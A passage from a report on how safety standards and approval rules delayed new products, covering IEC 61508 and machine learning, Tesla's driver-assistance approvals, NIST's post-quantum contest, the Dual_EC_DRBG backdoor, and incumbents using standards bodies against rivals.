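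Still, the FDA could authorise products without the final guidance. In February 2020, it authorised Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart, together with a plan for future changes. The guidance on such plans became final almost five years later.

### Who bore the delays

For AI-enabled devices and most of the heart devices that Stern studied, the approval requirement accounts for most of the wait, and missing guidance added months. A missing policy delayed Omnitrope by nearly two years, but only because approval was compulsory and the agency would not give an answer. The approval process delayed the salmon by 20 years, and the wait for a labelling document that Congress had made a legal condition of sale added another three.

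The burden depended heavily on what else a company had to sell. Novartis could afford to wait for Omnitrope and to sue, but AquaBounty had built its business around a single fish. It did not harvest its first commercial crop in the United States until 2021, and it stopped farming fish in December 2024, after years of losses that had several causes besides the import bar. The delays did little harm to companies with products already on the market. Pfizer kept selling Genotropin without competition from Omnitrope, and the salmon industry had three more years without competition from an engineered fish.

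Only the cloning request held producers back when no law stopped them from selling. It lasted for years because the industry was tiny, clones were worth more for breeding than as food, and many buyers did not want the product anyway. To comply with a similar request, frontier AI companies would have to give up products that more than a billion people already use.

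## ISO and IEC safety standards: machine learning in machinery and in cars

The FDA kept most food from clones off the market just by asking. A voluntary safety standard could do the same in a bigger industry if customers, certifiers and courts treated it as compulsory. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronics that protect people from dangerous equipment, is a good test of this idea. Many engineers read it as a ban on machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

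IEC 61508 and the standards based on it have probably kept machine learning out of some safety equipment, though nobody has measured how much. But the barrier is an old standard that committees have been slow to replace. The main safety standard for car electronics did not mention AI, and carmakers went ahead with machine learning wherever the law let them sell cars without approval.

| | Machine learning in rail and industrial safety functions | Tesla's driver assistance in the US | The same system in the EU |
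|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Uses that an assessor accepted as justified | Sale without prior approval | More limited driver assistance |
| Was the document late? | Yes, the 2010 edition is still current, and guidance on AI came only in 2024 | Yes, ISO's document on AI in cars came four years after the first release | Yes, UN rules took effect in 2024 and left gaps |
| Was the product late? | Probably, but nobody knows by how much | No | Yes, by more than three years |
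| Who could go ahead anyway? | Firms that kept machine learning outside the safety function | Any carmaker | Firms with a national approval |
| How did the wait end? | It continues | There was no wait | The Dutch authority approved the system in 2026, and an EU-wide decision is pending |

### What IEC 61508 requires

A chemical reactor may have a pressure sensor and a controller that shuts a valve when the pressure is too high. Together, the sensor, controller and valve perform a safety function. Engineers decide how reliable the function must be by estimating how dangerous the reactor would be without it. IEC 61508 divides the required reliability into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the most demanding.

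Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick, but a software fault is present from the start and appears only when certain conditions trigger it. For software, IEC 61508 therefore relies mainly on good development methods. It lists techniques and rates each one for each safety integrity level (SIL).

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) reports that IEC 61508-3, the part about software, rates "Artificial intelligence / fault correction" as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. At SIL 1, according to *AI at work* (2021), the table makes no recommendation for or against. These ratings come from the second edition, published in 2010. The railway standard EN 50716, which CENELEC published in 2023, is stricter.

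| Level | Allowed chance that a safety function fails when needed | IEC 61508 (2010): AI for fault correction | EN 50716 (2023): AI and machine learning in software architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | No recommendation | Not recommended |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | Not recommended | Not recommended |
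| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Not recommended | Not recommended |

The failure figures come from IEC 61508 and apply to functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown. Functions that work continuously have limits on failures per hour instead.

Fault correction is a narrow use of AI. Braband, who works for the train maker Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, who works for the certification company TÜV Rheinland, argue that the entry concerns a control system that uses AI to respond to its own faults, which would make the system unpredictable. A neural network that normally controls the system is a feature of it rather than a reaction to a fault, so the entry does not directly cover that use.

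Engineers can still use a technique that IEC 61508 rates "not recommended" if they justify it, according to Lundteigen's textbook chapter *Functional Safety and IEC 61508*. Yet Lundteigen also concludes that the 2010 edition "does not permit" AI, and Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act*, write that it practically forbids AI in many critical infrastructures.

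These stronger readings make more sense given the standard's other requirements. Developers must show that the software meets its specification and behaves predictably, and that people can understand and check it. Lundteigen points out that a machine learning system's specification is only implicit in its training data, and that nobody can review the result as they would ordinary code. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) also concludes that such software cannot meet the standards directly. Deleting the entry on fault correction would therefore not be enough to permit machine learning.

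A developer could try to rely on a record of safe operation instead. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million hours without failure for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4. The second figure follows from the SIL 4 limit of one dangerous failure per 100 million hours. A system failing at that rate would average three failures in 300 million hours and would have only about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of having none, so a failure-free record of that length is good evidence that the true rate is lower.

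A thousand copies running day and night accumulate 8.76 million hours a year, so they would need about four months to reach the SIL 1 figure and 34 years to reach the SIL 4 figure. Lundteigen adds that a software upgrade can invalidate the earlier experience, which is a particular problem for a model that its developer keeps retraining.

### How a voluntary standard becomes hard to ignore

A plant owner who needs a SIL 2 shutdown system usually wants proof that the equipment qualifies, so manufacturers often pay an independent company to certify it. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, also requires an independent assessment before a safety system starts operating.

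Certification can then build the standard into the tools that engineers use. Lundteigen describes a process controller made by the engineering company ABB and certified by TÜV SÜD. If a program breaks certain rules for its safety integrity level (SIL), ABB's software will not load it onto the controller. Engineers at the plant therefore have to work within IEC 61508 even if they have never read it.

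Assessors have a lot of discretion over unusual methods. If a railway supplier uses an approved combination of techniques, CENELEC's *EN 50716:2023* requires the assessor to accept the choice and check only that the supplier applied it correctly. If the supplier justifies a different combination, the assessor "may find this acceptable". A company that builds a signalling system around machine learning therefore risks a refusal after years of work, even though the standard does not forbid it.

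The law adds further pressure to follow the standards. Ladkin (2008) reports that Britain's Health and Safety Executive uses IEC 61508 to judge whether a company has reduced risk as far as is reasonably practicable, as English law requires. According to *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024), courts also treat IEC documents, even purely advisory ones, as a guide to accepted professional practice. A course at the University of Bremen teaches that engineers themselves may be liable if they deliberately disregard the applicable standards.

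There is much less evidence about insurance. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes a workshop on how to assess AI-enabled machines, which German statutory accident insurers attended. Their attendance shows they were interested in the problem, but not that any insurer refused to cover a machine because of IEC 61508.

### Slow progress on new documents

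Committees have started to fill the gap, mostly with advisory documents. In April 2022, CEN (2022) published a technical report on how machine learning affects the safety of machinery. It covers the hazards of machines that use machine learning, but not safety systems that use AI, such as a sensor that stops a machine when a person comes too close.

ISO and IEC were already drafting a broader report, TR 5469, in 2021. The final vote ended in December 2023, and they published it as *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) on 8 January 2024. The testing company Nemko explains that the report covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safeguards around an AI system, and AI used to develop ordinary safety software.

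TR 5469 imposes no requirements, so companies cannot earn certification under it as they can under IEC 61508. Its planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is a Technical Specification rather than a full standard. Lundteigen reports that work on a formal standard is under way.

TR 5469 may also not fit some existing systems. Ladkin's example is an experimental F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s, some twenty years before the report, with a neural network that helped the pilot keep control after damage. The report describes AI as a store of knowledge that a conventional program consults, but the F-15's network helped produce the control commands.

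For cars, ISO published a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, on 13 December 2024. It is a Publicly Available Specification, which ISO can issue without the full consensus process. It applies to AI in mass-produced road vehicles and describes how a manufacturer can argue that the risk is not unreasonable. By February 2026, ISO had already marked it for revision.

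### Whether the gap kept machine learning out

Sovrano and Masetti blame IEC 61508 for decades of delay in using AI to make energy and other infrastructure more efficient. Their examples include detecting faults in railway equipment and predicting nuisance alarms in chemical plants. But these examples come from research papers, which can show that an idea is promising, not that the standard stopped a product a company had ready. *Assurance Cases* makes a similar complaint about mobile robots, which commonly depend on machine learning to perceive their surroundings.

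The most direct evidence comes from the railways. In April 2026, CENELEC circulated a draft amendment to EN 50716, due in April 2027, that clarifies the text on AI but keeps the existing rating. According to iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications*, the committee found it difficult to relax the rating because mature, widely accepted standards for checking AI in safety-critical systems did not yet exist. So the railway committee is waiting for progress elsewhere, but the general committees have so far produced mostly advice.

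Still, faster committees might not have helped much. The draft also lists four technical problems that engineers cannot yet be confident of solving: ensuring that the training data are complete enough, checking a program whose structure they can't analyse, confirming that it has learned the right function, and protecting it against inputs designed to mislead it. A careful railway would hesitate over these problems even without a standard, and they probably delay both the standard and the product.

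Sovrano and Masetti expected the EU's AI Act to lead to a revision or replacement of IEC 61508 by 2024, which they thought would probably open critical infrastructure to AI. But the 2010 edition is still current, so the restrictive rating has lasted through more than a decade of rapid progress in machine learning.

Companies can often avoid the problem by keeping machine learning outside the safety function. A factory robot might use it to plan a route while a conventional light barrier stops the robot if anything crosses a line. EN 50716 recommends a similar arrangement called a safety bag, an independent computer that monitors the main one and prevents unsafe actions. But a simple monitor may not be able to tell a person from a cardboard box, so the robot stops more often than necessary.

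Machine learning can also help write and test conventional software. The draft railway amendment explains that the rating does not directly apply to such tools. Critical Software's *AI in railway software* offers railway companies a way to use generative AI in development, although the vendor reads the standard as prohibiting AI in the safety software itself.

A third option is to keep a person in charge. Braband and Schäbe note that an assistance system normally needs no SIL if a human can always override it. Carmakers have used a version of this idea to sell software that drives while the owner remains responsible.

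### The same driving software under two legal systems

Sovrano and Masetti knew of only one safety standard that left room for AI. This was ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics, which did not discourage AI because it did not mention it. Manufacturers have since put machine learning into cars on public roads, but the contrast with railways may have other causes. Cars need software that recognises pedestrians and other traffic, which is hard to write by hand, and a carmaker can spread the cost over far more vehicles than a train maker can.

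Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" allows a better comparison, because the company has offered it in both the United States and Europe. The system steers, brakes and changes lanes in ordinary traffic, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

American carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal safety standards. No such standard covered Tesla's Full Self-Driving software, so Tesla did not need approval to release it. Tesla released a test version to selected customers in October 2020 and offered it to all buyers in North America in November 2022. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls once a car is on the road. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars at the agency's request to change the software.

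Countries that apply the United Nations vehicle regulations, including all EU members, require type approval, which means a manufacturer must show a government authority that a model meets the rules before selling it. A UN regulation for such driver assistance took effect in September 2024, but it did not cover everything that Tesla's system does. EU law lets a national authority approve new technology that falls outside the rules, at first only for its own country. Other countries can then accept that approval, and a committee of member states can extend it to the whole EU.

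Tesla took this route through RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, which had approved the system by the end of April 2026. That was about five and a half years after the first American release and nearly three and a half years after the general release. The road safety campaign group ETSC warned in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that the committee could extend the approval across the EU within weeks. The committee had not done so by December, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as the possible date of a vote. In the meantime, seven EU countries had cleared the system, according to AUTO BILD's *Bekommt Teslas FSD (überwacht) die EU-Zustimmung?*.

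When Tesla launched its system in the United States, neither the US nor Europe had an agreed standard for AI in cars. ISO published one four years later, so the lack of a standard did not keep the system from American drivers. In Europe, the system was legally blocked because it needed approval and the rules had gaps, much as new cements were under EU construction law.

Tesla's conduct also suggests that this bar was a real constraint. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes messages obtained by Reuters in which the company pressed the regulator, RDW, to scale back its review and objected to a 365,000-euro bill. A company with no product ready would have had little reason to do so.

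But the approval requirement may not explain the whole gap. Tesla developed the system mainly on North American roads and would have needed time to adapt it to European signs and junctions even without the requirement. The gap also includes any time before Tesla was ready to apply.

The software that Europeans received in 2026 was also several years more advanced than the first American release, and regulators obtained further concessions. Nedelea reports in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany* that Germany's transport ministry backed EU-wide approval after agreeing with Tesla on technical and liability questions. Tesla offered to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" to make the driver's responsibility clearer. In November, RDW approved a change that reduced how far the software can exceed the speed limit from 50 percent to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin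 Cut to 10% From 50%*).

It is harder to say whether Europeans were safer for having waited. Tesla cites its own data in favour of approval, while *FSD Supervised in Europa* (Machnig, 2026) points to fatal crashes in the United States. After 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel, a US congressman asked NHTSA whether the car's driver monitoring works (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). None of this evidence compares similar drivers on similar roads with and without the software.

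While waiting for approval in Europe, Tesla kept improving the system with paying customers in North America, so the approval requirement delayed the system's use in Europe far more than its development.

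## NIST and cryptography: what a slow process finds and what happens meanwhile

Nobody can yet show that waiting for Tesla's driving software has made Europeans safer. The benefits of waiting are easier to see in cryptography, because weak designs are usually exposed when somebody publishes an attack that others can check. From 2016 to 2024, NIST led an open review of new encryption methods, and researchers broke dozens of them. Browser makers and network companies were already using some of the candidates before the review ended. American government agencies mostly waited, because purchasing rules required it.

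NIST had earlier approved a random number generator, Dual_EC_DRBG, that probably contained a back door. An ISO/IEC committee refused to adopt two ciphers, Simon and Speck, although nobody had found a serious flaw in them.

| | Post-quantum encryption | Dual_EC_DRBG | Simon and Speck |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Any private use, but US civilian agencies could not buy it for normal operations from 2022 | Any private use | Any private use |
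| Was the document late? | No, though it took almost eight years | No, but NIST was late to withdraw it | The committee never approved it |
| Was the product late? | Not in browsers, but yes in most US agencies | No, it was on sale before NIST's approval | Google dropped a planned use |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | Companies and private users | Any software maker | Any manufacturer |
| How did the wait end? | NIST published three standards in 2024 | NIST advised against using it in 2013 | The committee cancelled the project in 2018 |

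### Almost eight years of attacks

When a browser connects to a bank, it uses public-key cryptography to agree on a secret key with the bank's computer and to check a digital signature that proves the bank's identity. The usual methods depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve. No such machine exists yet, but a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them once one is built. Post-quantum cryptography replaces these methods with ones meant to resist quantum computers.

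NIST looked for replacements through one of its open contests, in which researchers attack each other's designs. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) and *Status Report on the Fourth Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Bros and colleagues, 2025) record how the field of candidates narrowed.

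| Date | Step | Designs |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | NIST called for submissions | |
| November–December 2017 | Submissions closed and the first round began | 82 submitted, 69 accepted |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 7 finalists and 8 alternates |
| July 2022 | NIST chose designs to standardise | 4 chosen, 4 kept for further study |
| August 2023 | NIST published draft standards | 3 |
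| August 2024 | NIST published final standards | 3 |
| March 2025 | NIST chose a backup for key agreement | 1 |

NIST made the decisions itself, so a team could not hold out for its own design the way a firm can on a consensus committee. In 2022 the agency hoped to publish the standards by 2024, and it did.

Two of the designs failed badly in 2022. Rainbow, which dates from 2005, was one of the three signature finalists. Beullens writes in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop* that research on attacking it seemed to settle down after 2008, until its entry in the contest prompted people to look again. Beullens had already found an attack that made the smallest version about a million times easier to break, but Rainbow's designers argued that it still met NIST's requirements.

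The new attack starts with a random guess, which is useful about once in 15 tries. Testing each guess means solving a system of equations, which took 3 hours and 32 minutes. An attacker with an ordinary laptop would therefore need about 53 hours (15.06 × 3.53) to recover a secret key for the smallest second-round version and forge the key owner's signature. Beullens estimated that the enlarged version in the final round would take 256 times as much work, or about a year and a half on the same laptop, and NIST dropped Rainbow.

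SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, lasted slightly longer. NIST kept it for further study in July 2022, after more than four and a half years of review. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack exploited extra information in SIKE's public keys. SIKE's designers acknowledged that it was insecure.

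In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Daniel Bernstein, a cryptographer who had entered several designs of his own, counts a design as broken if its smallest version turned out to be weaker than NIST's minimum. By that measure, researchers eventually broke 48 percent of the 69 accepted designs. They also broke 25 percent of those that were still unbroken after the first round, and 36 percent of those that NIST had picked for the second.

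The last figure gives a rough idea of how much the extra years helped. If NIST had standardised a few of its favourites in early 2019, it would have run a substantial risk of choosing at least one bad design. The figure overstates that risk, because designers could repair some of these candidates by using larger keys, and because NIST would have chosen more carefully for a final standard than for another round of study.

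Reviewing the mathematics does not catch every danger. Bernstein points out on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) that many security failures come from software bugs that nobody could find by reading the specification. He therefore recommends keeping the older encryption as a second layer even now that the standards are final.

### Browsers did not wait

Google tested a post-quantum method in an experimental version of its Chrome browser in July 2016, before NIST had called for submissions. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for millions of websites, tested SIKE and another of NIST's candidates on real connections.

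The companies limited the risk by using each candidate together with an established method. In such a hybrid, the browser and the website agree on one secret by the old method and another by the new one, then mix both into the final key. An attacker has to break both methods to work out that key. After researchers broke SIKE, traffic from the experiment was still as well protected as ordinary web traffic.

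Cloudflare switched on hybrid encryption by default in October 2022, three months after NIST chose a key-agreement method called Kyber and almost two years before the final standard. Users did not benefit until their browsers supported it too. Chrome turned it on by default for desktop users in spring 2024, and heise online's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth since then to browser updates. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reported that most of the human traffic Cloudflare handled used post-quantum encryption. The share of all traffic, including automated traffic, rose from 32 percent in the third quarter of 2025 to 57 percent a year later, according to TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026*.

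Companies took a risk by deploying Kyber before it was final, as they had with draft-based Wi-Fi. The final version, which NIST renamed ML-KEM, was incompatible with the one they had deployed, so they had to switch. But browsers update themselves, so switching was far cheaper than replacing a hospital's wireless equipment.

The contest still influenced these companies. They experimented freely before 2022, but Cloudflare made the new encryption a default only after NIST had picked a winner. The companies apparently needed only NIST's judgement about which design was safest, which came two years before the finished document.

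### Why government buyers waited

NIST ran the contest under a federal information security law, as its *Call for Proposals* explains. NIST's cryptographic standards are compulsory for civilian agencies but not for private companies. An agency that needs encryption must generally buy a product whose encryption component an accredited laboratory has tested and NIST has validated. *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Regenscheid, 2026) describes these validation programmes as a way for NIST to inform federal purchasing.

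A product cannot get validation for a method that NIST has not approved, and NIST treats unvalidated encryption as no protection. So a post-quantum product might have been legal to sell and better than the alternatives, but an agency could not rely on it to meet the rules. NIST did allow hybrids that combined a post-quantum method with an approved older one, which supplied the official protection.

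In May 2022, the White House told civilian agencies in National Security Memorandum 10 not to buy commercial post-quantum products for normal operations until NIST had released its first standards. It encouraged them to test such products in the meantime. This legal restriction applied to customers rather than manufacturers and lasted 27 months.

The ban protected agencies from buying something like SIKE, which failed less than three months later. But a hybrid would also have protected them, and would have started protecting long-lived secrets from anyone recording them. For key agreement, at least, the browser companies' approach looks better because they got most of the benefit of the review without postponing the product.

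The wait continued after NIST published the standards in August 2024, because products still needed validation. NIST (2024) urged administrators to start immediately, and the head of the project said there was "no need to wait for future standards". But CyberScoop (2026) reported that NIST had shed more than 700 jobs since 2025, including 89 at the laboratory that tests and validates the government's encryption. A finished standard can't reach agencies quickly if there are too few people to check products against it.

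Government purchasing policy delayed early post-quantum products but now creates demand for standardized ones. A new executive order sets a 2030 deadline for migrating to post-quantum cryptography, according to Cloudflare Radar's *Post-quantum encryption adoption from AS14466*. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) sets out how agencies and their suppliers should replace the older methods. Private companies never had to follow either the earlier policy or the current one.

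### AI joins the review

Researchers continue to attack cryptographic standards after they are published. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography that one of its AI models had found. The security of lattice cryptography depends on the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, one of NIST's signature standards, use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient. The main result is a quantum attack that exploits this structure.

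Anthropic had shared the work two weeks earlier with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack does not threaten the current standards in practice. The attack needs far more computation to break them than previously known attacks do. Even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few to break the smallest versions.

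If the number of structured components stays fixed and each has size n, the attack takes about n^O(log n) steps. The result matters because, for large n, this grows much more slowly than the number of steps in earlier attacks. NIST's standards keep n at 256 and add components to increase security, so they do not grow in the way that most favours the attack. The panel expects improvements soon, but it is an open question whether any will make real systems easier to break.

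On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organisations to move to them faster. The panel agreed that people should not delay, since a quantum computer could break the old methods with far fewer resources. It also recommended hybrids and asked standards bodies to prioritise methods based on different mathematics.

NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM in March 2025 so that a single mathematical breakthrough would not leave it without a secure method. But it expected the HQC standard to take about two more years, so the backup was not ready when the lattice results appeared. NIST is also waiting for ISO to standardize Classic McEliece, another alternative, because it does not want to create an incompatible version. Here, slow standard-setting reduces security because it delays alternatives to ML-KEM.

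AI has already changed the outcome of another NIST contest, for additional signature methods. Encryption Consulting, a security vendor, reports that HAWK's team withdrew the candidate in July 2026 after Anthropic disclosed an attack that halved its effective security margin. HAWK had reached the third round two months earlier.

Such results suggest that a review is better measured by the skilled effort that goes into finding flaws than by the number of years it lasts. AI can fit more of that effort into less time. It also makes past reviews less reassuring, because a design that survived eight years of human attacks may not have faced the attacks AI can now find.

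Keeping the old methods while waiting is also risky. On 2 December, American security agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption now in use, though the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of sensitive government networks to remove several unapproved methods, including some that websites commonly use.

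### Dual_EC_DRBG: a suspect design that passed

Encryption needs random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. In 2006 NIST approved four methods of generating them, including Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA had promoted. A consensus committee of ISO and IEC had already included it in a standard the year before.

The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number s and produces output as follows:

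1. It multiplies Q by s and takes one coordinate of the resulting point, which is 256 bits long.
2. It discards 16 bits and outputs the other 240.
3. It multiplies P by s and uses a coordinate of that point as the next secret number.

Suppose somebody knows a number d for which P = dQ. They can take one output, try all 65,536 possibilities for the missing 16 bits, and so recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives:

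d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

That point contains the next secret number, and a little more output shows which of the 65,536 guesses was right. From then on, they can predict everything the generator produces. Whoever chose P and Q could have arranged to know d, and no one else would have been able to tell.

Researchers had warned in 2006 that the output was not as random as it should be. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft publicly demonstrated the possible back door. The standard let users generate their own points, but a product that needed federal validation had to use the published ones, which the NSA had supplied without showing how it chose them.

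NIST did not advise people to stop using the generator until September 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. It removed the generator from the standard in 2015. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA knows d, but the leaked documents and the generator's design make a deliberate back door the most likely explanation.

Few programmers would have chosen Dual_EC_DRBG on its merits, because it was far slower than the alternatives. The developers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, added it at a sponsor's request. In 2013 they discovered that a bug had made their version unusable, and nobody had ever complained about it.

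RSA Security, a major supplier of encryption software, made the Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator the default in one of its products in 2004, before NIST approved it. Reuters reported in 2013 that the NSA had paid the company $10 million under a contract that included this default setting, and that the NSA then cited this early use to help win NIST's approval. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

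Juniper Networks put the generator in its firewalls with a different point Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that point with another, which would have let them decrypt private connections passing through the firewalls. Juniper did not disclose the problem until December 2015.

The standard therefore did not delay deployment, and NIST's approval made a dangerous product look trustworthy. Experts demonstrated the flaw while the standard was in force, but NIST left the standard in place for another six years. In the post-quantum contest, by contrast, NIST dropped Rainbow within months of the attack on it.

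### Simon and Speck: a refusal based on distrust

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices that run ordinary encryption poorly. Its representatives later asked an ISO/IEC committee to add the ciphers to an international standard.

Reuters reported in 2017 that delegates from several countries, including Germany, Japan and Israel, were resisting. Some said openly that they did not trust the designers after Dual_EC_DRBG. They also complained that the NSA had not properly explained its design choices, and that the smallest versions offered too little security. The NSA offered to drop the weaker versions, but in April 2018 the committee cancelled the project.

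The committee may have rejected two good designs. Nobody had published a practical attack on the full ciphers, and nobody has shown that they contain a back door. But refusing them was a reasonable precaution, because the committee's members could not rule out a hidden weakness and other ciphers for small devices were available.

The ciphers remained legal and available online after the refusal. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt storage on cheap Android phones, and Linux, which Android is built on, added the cipher in June 2018. After widespread criticism, Google designed an alternative called Adiantum from established components, and Linux removed Speck later that year. The ISO/IEC decision was probably only part of the reason, since many Linux users distrusted the NSA anyway.

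Later in 2018, a different ISO/IEC committee approved both ciphers for radio identification tags, such as those that track goods in a warehouse.

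## How incumbents have used standards bodies against competitors

The delegates who rejected Simon and Speck feared a hidden weakness, but other committee members have kept products out of standards because they sold competing ones. Capture occurs when the firms affected by a rule-making process control it, so that the result serves them instead of its stated purpose. Capture suggests that standards may hold back newcomers while established firms carry on, rather than acting as a moratorium on everyone.

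American companies used standards bodies against competitors in boiler controls, electrical wiring and telephones. In each case, customers or officials already enforced a rule that favoured the established product, so the incumbent could win by keeping that rule in place. Microsoft, by contrast, needed a new standard in 2007, so it used its influence to speed up the process.

| | Hydrolevel's boiler control | Plastic electrical conduit | Telephone equipment from AT&T's rivals | Microsoft's Office Open XML |
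|---|---|---|---|---|
| What was allowed meanwhile? | Sale, though buyers feared it broke the code | Sale, but not installation where officials enforced the code | Connection through a device rented from the telephone company | Sale of Microsoft Office |
| Was the document late? | No, the code already existed | Yes, by one three-year edition | Yes, the federal rules took almost nine years | No, ISO and IEC used a fast track |
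| Was the product late? | No, but it lost sales | Yes, in many places | Some products were, and others cost more to use | No |
| Who could go ahead anyway? | The established manufacturer | Makers of steel conduit | AT&T | Microsoft and its competitors |
| How did the wait end? | In a lawsuit, decided in 1982 | The 1984 code admitted the product for low buildings | Federal registration replaced the device in 1977 | ISO and IEC approved the format in 2008 |

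### A letter about boilers

A heating boiler that runs short of water can explode. The boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) therefore requires a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low. ASME has no power to impose its code, but by 1984, 46 states and all ten Canadian provinces had made it law.

McDonnell & Miller had long dominated the market for these devices. In the 1960s a small company called Hydrolevel introduced one with a time delay, so that surging and bubbling water would not trigger it. In 1971 Hydrolevel won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer, Brooklyn Union Gas.

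John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of an ASME subcommittee, as Quimbee's *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corporation* notes. The subcommittee interpreted the code for heating boilers, and its chairman, T. R. Hardin, worked for a boiler insurance company. A lawyer in the case later told the US Supreme Court that the two men and other McDonnell & Miller officers had discussed over dinner how to get an answer from ASME's boiler committee that would help the company against Hydrolevel.

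McDonnell & Miller used an ordinary procedure against Hydrolevel. Anyone could write to ASME to ask what its code meant, so the company asked whether a device with a time delay complied. James and Hardin had helped draft the question. ASME's staff forwarded it to Hardin, who could answer without consulting the rest of the subcommittee as long as the answer was unofficial. The reply went out on ASME's stationery and warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. McDonnell & Miller then used it to persuade customers that Hydrolevel's product violated the code.

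Hydrolevel learned of ASME's letter from a former customer in 1972 and complained. By then James chaired the subcommittee, and ASME stood by its answer. James's part in writing the inquiry that prompted it became public only at a Senate hearing in 1975.

Hydrolevel sued ASME and the two men's companies. The companies settled, and a jury found ASME liable, although the judge's instructions had been more favourable to ASME than the law required. The US Supreme Court upheld ASME's liability in 1982. It held that ASME was liable even if it gained nothing from the scheme, because James and Hardin had acted with apparent authority, meaning that outsiders had good reason to think they spoke for ASME. The Court reasoned that liability would encourage standards bodies to police their own committees. In 2004 Congress limited what standards bodies owe to actual damages if they notify the government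 of their work, but companies that misuse the process can still owe three times as much.

James and Hardin needed only a single letter to turn an existing rule against a new product, without a slow committee or a change to the code. Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. The American custom of limiting each interest to a third of the seats on a safety committee would not have helped, because they did not need to win a vote.

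### A packed meeting

Electrical conduit is the tubing that protects wires inside a building. It is covered by the National Electrical Code, which the National Fire Protection Association revises every three years. Many states and cities adopt the code as law, and many insurers, inspectors and contractors refuse products that fall outside it. In 1980 the code allowed steel conduit. A company called Indian Head proposed adding its plastic conduit, which it said was easier to bend and cheaper to install.

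One of the association's expert panels approved the proposal, which then needed a simple majority at the annual meeting. Allied Tube, the country's largest maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to fill the meeting with new members who would vote against it. They recruited 230 people. Allied supplied 155 of them, including staff from divisions that sold no electrical products and the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on fees and attendance. Their organisers told the recruits where to sit and used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell them when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

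Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which found that the steel companies had circumvented the rules without breaking them. The 1984 edition allowed the plastic conduit in buildings of up to three storeys, so the vote delayed Indian Head by about three years wherever people followed the code strictly.

The plastic did raise a real safety question because it could give off toxic fumes if it burned in a tall building. But few of the recruits spoke at the meeting or gave any technical reason for their votes. A jury found that packing the meeting was not the least restrictive way to express opposition, and it put Indian Head's lost profits at $3.8 million before the damages were tripled.

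Allied argued that it had only been lobbying. American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby legislators together, and governments routinely turned the code into law. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988 because the association was private and many of its voters had a financial interest in the result. Allied could still present evidence against plastic conduit or lobby governments directly.

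### A device that only rivals needed

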